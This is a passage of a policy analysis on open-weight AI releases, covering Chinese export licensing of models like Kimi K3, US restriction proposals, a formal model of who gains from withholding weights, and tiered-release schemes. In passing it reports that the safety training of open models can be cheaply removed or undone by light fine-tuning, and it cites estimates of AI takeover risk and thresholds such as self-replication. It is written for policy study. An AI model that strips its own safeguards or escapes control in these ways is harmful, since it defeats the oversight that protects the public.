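A second reading is that China wants leverage over countries that rely on its models. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so. Recent use of the export list supports this reading. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years officials have mostly used the list for technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, likewise thinks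 Beijing increasingly regards the hacking abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets.

This leverage would be weaker than China's leverage over rare earths, because factories need a continuing supply of rare-earth magnets, while a downloaded model can be used indefinitely. Beijing could threaten only to withhold future models, and that threat would be less effective if companies elsewhere published good ones.

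Alibaba's decision looks more like a commercial one. It had already kept a top model private by April, six months before the draft, and Webster read that as company strategy because DeepSeek and Moonshot went on publishing theirs. A developer that gives away its best model lets other companies earn money from running it. Moonshot instead addresses this through its licence for K3, which requires any company that sells access to AI models and earns more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

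These motives can coexist, and different officials and companies may care about different ones. The first licensing decisions will be better evidence of motive than the draft. If officials approve models that are weak at hacking and refuse strong ones, whatever the buyer's country, they are probably worried about safety. If their decisions depend on the buyer's country, they want leverage. If they approve everything automatically, that would suggest Beijing mainly wanted to know what its companies were exporting, and companies would still choose between open and hosted models themselves.

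The licences would still not protect against repression. Officials in a closed autocracy would decide which foreign governments get the technology, and they have no obvious reason to refuse a friendly government because of how it treats its citizens.

### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

The debate in Washington has been over whether to ban Chinese models or restrict them in other ways. In late July, some American officials reportedly called for investigations of Chinese AI companies and threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that this had no basis in fact or law and that it would defend its interests, according to Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*.

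American technology companies opposed sweeping limits on downloadable models in a letter published on 24 July. The number of signatories reportedly rose from 25 to 50 within a day and came to include OpenAI and Google, but Amazon and Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, backed the campaign. Nvidia has an obvious interest in it because everyone who runs an open model needs chips. The signatories argued that open models help security research and let organisations run AI on private infrastructure. Hugging Face's experience that month supports both points.

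Sanctions on Moonshot could cost it money, since they might prevent large American cloud companies from signing the agreement that its licence requires. A ban could protect American agencies from hidden behaviour in Chinese models. But an American law would do little to stop a foreign police force from using K3 if it already has the model on its own machines. The ban would mostly restrict American businesses, which would have to switch to models that may cost more.

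Another approach is to develop open models that governments like Japan's could build on instead of DeepSeek or Qwen. Shivam reports that in March 2026 Nvidia brought together developers including Mistral AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab to build strong open models. Oppressive states could download these models too, but the added risk depends on what they can already download. An American open model no better than K3 would add little to what they have for general work. But K3 is far behind the best American models at hacking, so publishing a model that hacks better than K3 could still give them new capabilities.

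## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Kimi K3 is clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models, but a state that wants those models' abilities can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through resellers. A hospital's security team can't lawfully do most of that. Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders longer than the state it targets. That alone doesn't make withholding a mistake, because openness and restriction have other effects too.

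### The case for openness

People who run an open model on their own machines don't have to trust its developer with their data. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, calls a hosted provider's promises of confidentiality "parchment guarantees". Outsiders who have the weights can also search for hidden behaviour and check the developer's claims. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some research on how models work internally needs the weights, which an API does not reveal. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who wrote it, work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and for Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open weights.

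Users can adapt an open model to purposes its original developer would ignore, such as working in a language with few speakers. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Qwen and 140,000 of Llama, according to AI Frontiers.

Open weights also let more people work on defence. A volunteer who maintains an obscure program, for example, may know its weak points better than any AI company does. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open models. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers.

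The last argument is that closed models concentrate power in a few companies. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that governments could also interfere with access to information. The American order against Fable 5 in June shows that this worry is realistic.

Open models can help people who live under authoritarian regimes. Anthropic's regional ban shuts out a dissident in Iran as well as the secret police. The dissident can run an open model offline and leave no record of the prompts on anyone's server.

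In August 2025, AI Frontiers also claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That now looks wrong for hacking, given that Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in September 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The arguments about privacy and dependence don't rely on this claim.

### The case for restriction

A developer can't recall published weights, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

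Most misusers don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because once a skilled team has done so and posted the result, anyone can download it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of such models, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. An open-weight release therefore gives new abilities to people who could never have stolen or distilled a model themselves.

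These people could do more harm than the states. The post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses that such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

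The author nevertheless does not campaign against releasing such models. Open weights help independent safety researchers, whose work could lower the risk that AI systems eventually take over. The author puts that risk at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction could save more lives. The author's position would change once models could make AI research about 1.5 times faster, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help.

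One commenter objected that safety researchers mostly use small open models. If so, a developer could publish a small model and withhold the large one, and research would still get most of the benefit. The author replied that researchers will probably use larger models in future. The objection seems strong for now, because the argument for accepting so many deaths depends on the benefit to research, and the most dangerous models may contribute little to that research.

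### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Releasing a model can lead to harm yet add almost no marginal risk. For example, a criminal might use a new model to write phishing emails when ten free models would have worked equally well.

OpenAI tried to measure this for gpt-oss by comparing it with closed models and with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). On a test of practical biology knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models, and the leading open models did about as well (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than what people already had.

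The answer depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. A hosted model may be just as capable as an open one, but someone the provider would ban can't easily use it instead. Comparing an open release with closed models can therefore make it look safer than it is.

The baseline for this comparison also changes with every release. If ten developers publish models in turn, and each model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total risk rises by 63%, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer could guard against it by also comparing its model with a fixed set, such as the best open models of two years earlier.

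Marginal risk also differs from one user to another. K3 adds little for a ministry that already has an equally good model, but a lot for one that has none. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open models compared with closed ones as still unclear. A single figure for all users would hide the differences between them.

### How much access each side loses

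Commey therefore calculates the effect of withholding a model separately for each group. The work is a preprint and its numbers are illustrative assumptions, but it helps show which facts an argument about delay depends on.

While a developer withholds its model, both sophisticated adversaries and the many scattered defenders look for an adequate substitute. Adversaries obtain one at a constant rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a constant rate of λ_D, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey starts with λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, which give average waits of about 13 months for adversaries and 17 for defenders.

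Commey also assumes that access counts for less the later it comes. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. The total access a group can expect then follows in three steps:

1. A group that obtains a substitute at time T keeps it from then on. Adding up the discounted value of all later access gives e^(−ρT)/ρ.
2. T is random. With a constant rate λ, the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ).
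3. Expected discounted access is therefore λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

The formula gives adversaries 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years of access, and defenders 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Because the result always rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

Immediate release would give both groups 1/ρ, or about 2.86 discounted years. Withholding the model therefore deprives defenders of about 0.95 of a discounted year and adversaries of about 0.77, which is less but still substantial. A government might reasonably accept that trade if an adversary could do far more harm with the model than a defender could prevent.

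A group denied a model may have several ways to obtain a substitute. The rates at which these succeed add up, so each extra route shortens the expected wait. A rival's open release helps both sides, while theft, illicit distillation and stolen access keys mostly help adversaries. Those extra routes matter less as Chinese companies publish more good models.

Differences in computing power matter too, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3, more than a small hospital can afford. Commey tested a scenario in which defenders and adversaries receive the weights on the same day but need different amounts of time to use them. Immediate release with safeguards worked better than giving selected defenders a head start only when defenders were ready first.

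### When release helps the adversary more

A government may care less about total access than about who has the capability on a particular date. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ has one by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and release helps the group only if it doesn't. If the model has usefulness *q* to the group, release adds *q* × e^(−λt) on average.

The table shows the gain one year after release. The first row applies the formula to Commey's starting values, and the other two are Commey's counterexamples.

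| Case | λ_S, λ_D | Usefulness to adversary, defender | Adversary's gain | Defender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.95, 0.70 | 1.10, 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| The model is much more useful for attack | 2, 0.5 | 5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The second row could describe a poor dictatorship with no AI companies and few skilled hackers, facing Western banks that can buy access to almost any model. Publishing a model would help the dictatorship nearly four times as much as the banks. In the third row, adversaries find substitutes faster but still gain more from release, because the model is five times as useful to them. This could happen with a model that finds flaws much faster than people can fix them.

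Casual misusers have almost no other way to get a strong model, so their λ is close to zero and they gain the model's full usefulness.

### How fast a substitute justifies release

Commey also compares the total costs and benefits of release and restriction. In the simplest version, publishing the weights is better when

(b + h − m)/ρ − I > H/(λ_S + ρ)

The right-hand side is the harm that adversaries do because release gives them the model sooner. H is the harm they can do with it per year. The left-hand side covers the other effects of release. Each year, release brings extra benefits b, such as privacy and competition, lets defenders prevent harm h, and allows casual misuse m. I is the one-time harm from irreversible losses.

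Suppose adversaries can do one unit of harm a year and the left-hand side is half a unit. Release is then better if λ_S is above 1.65, meaning that adversaries would wait less than about seven months on average for a substitute. If there are so many casual misusers that the left-hand side is negative, restriction is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

A state that already has an adequate substitute gains nothing from the release, so the right-hand side is zero. Withholding the model may still be right, but only if it prevents casual misuse or irreversible losses. With Commey's starting values, b is 0.26, m is about 0.21 and ρ × I is about 0.13. Releasing a model with safeguards is then better if it lets defenders prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year.

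This case fits hacking better than domestic repression. A company can use a model to repair the software that a foreign intelligence agency wants to attack, but a family in Xinjiang can't use one to stop the police from reading its phone records, so h is much smaller for repression. If the police already have a good enough model, withholding another one doesn't protect the family, and the decision has to depend on other users.

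Whether a substitute is adequate also depends on the task, such as summarising police reports or breaking into power stations.

### When a head start works

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights τ years later. If the defenders finish their protection at a rate of μ per year, the probability that they do so before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is

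μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat the adversary if they have unlimited time. The second lowers that chance because the window closes after τ years.

| Defenders' average time to finish | Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | Chance of success in a one-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ_S = 4) | 11% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 26% |
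| 3 months (μ = 4) | 3 months (λ_S = 4) | 50% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 70% |

The first row is Commey's example, and the others use the same formula. In that example, a longer window would hardly help, because the chance of success is only one in nine even with an unlimited window. If defenders took three months instead of two years, the chance would rise to 50%. Paying people to write and install patches may therefore help more than another six months of secrecy, especially for open-source projects with a long backlog of unpatched flaws.

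The formula treats the defenders as one group that either finishes or doesn't. In practice, some will finish in a week and others never will. Somebody may also leak the model.

### Which policy wins

Commey then compares four policies in a more complex version, where a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionate harm. Commey calculates the results for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, then repeats this with narrower and wider input ranges. Higher scores are better, and all four policies score below zero because harm outweighs benefits.

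| Policy | Score at the starting values | Share of wins, middle ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

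In the narrow ranges, controlled access wins 7.7% of the time. Its share is more than four times as large in the wide ranges, although the model is the same. Someone who wanted to defend either openness or restriction could probably find ranges that support their position. The shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and the 43.6% is not evidence for publishing any particular AI model.

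Within the middle ranges, controlled access wins 25.3% of the time when adversaries find substitutes slowest and 12.9% when they find them fastest. It wins 2.5% of the time when casual misuse is lowest and 38.2% when it is highest. Within these ranges, casual misuse therefore changes the result about three times as much as the adversaries' speed does. People debating whether China will catch up anyway may be focusing on the less important question.

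Open weights with safeguards often do well even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards. The safeguards still reduce casual misuse by 62% at the starting values, while making defensive work 13% less effective. The 62% figure could be much too high if skilled people post versions without safeguards soon after release.

Nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders obtain substitutes for a withheld model. The AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking is only a starting point, because a spy agency may find a substitute other than an open model. Commey's model assumes that the two groups obtain substitutes independently, but a release like K3 reaches both on the same day.

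### Proposals for tiered release

Several writers want to match openness to the risk of each model. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model, even after accounting for the risk that others will modify it to cause harm. A yellow model needs a staged release, access limited to approved users, or continued hosting by the developer. A red model stays unreleased until its risk falls.

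*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes sorting AI models into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A regulator would rate each model from one to three on capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and intended use and safety. The highest of the four ratings would set the tier. A moderately capable agent that can acquire resources on its own would therefore go in the top tier, where nobody may publish the weights.

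*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests letting verified researchers download some risky models, much as medical databases give access to approved scientists. Others could experiment in a sandbox, where they use the model without receiving its weights. The sandbox is safer, because a single approved researcher could make a downloaded model public by leaking its weights.

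The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the companies would have to publish open models that can compete with Chinese ones, on a regular schedule and after independent safety evaluations. But a police ministry could also use an open model that outperforms China's Qwen, so the evaluators would need to check which tasks the new model does better.

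| Proposal | What the developer would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | The most harm a well-funded team could do after altering the model, how well safeguards survive, and the risk added beyond existing models |
| *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* | Dangerous abilities, how far the model acts without supervision, and whether safeguards survive harmful fine-tuning |
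| Özcan and colleagues | Performance in specific threat scenarios, set out in a structured argument that release is safe |
| Manhattan Institute | Results of independent risk evaluations, and ability compared with Chinese open models |
| AI Frontiers, which wants openness by default | Known and foreseeable risks, checked by outside evaluators before release |
| Commey | Each group's time to a substitute, the number of new misusers, the time defenders need to finish their protection, and how often filters block legitimate work |

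Testing the safeguards may be the hardest part. Tse and colleagues report that some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge fail after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They recommend attacking the model in every way a downloader could, including fine-tuning it, merging it with other models and editing its weights directly. They also want stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones with the same abilities, because these tests can still miss something.

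Outsiders need to check companies' test results, because a company that sells access to its models profits from restriction, and one that wants to undercut a competitor may profit from giving its model away. After OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues.

The proposals are much better suited to preventing biological and cyber attacks than to preventing repression. The red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI, but not a government's surveillance of its own population. Under the MAIAM scheme, national AI safety institutes would help decide who gets the strongest models. In an authoritarian regime, such an institute could approve the secret police as a responsible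 organisation.

A developer could fill this gap with a profile of the user it wants to stop. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An interior ministry might have plenty of money, staff and time but few AI specialists. The developer could then test its new model and the best downloadable one on the same police work, such as linking phone and travel records or translating Uyghur messages, and compare their errors and the staff time each saves. A small difference would mean withholding the weights barely hinders the ministry.
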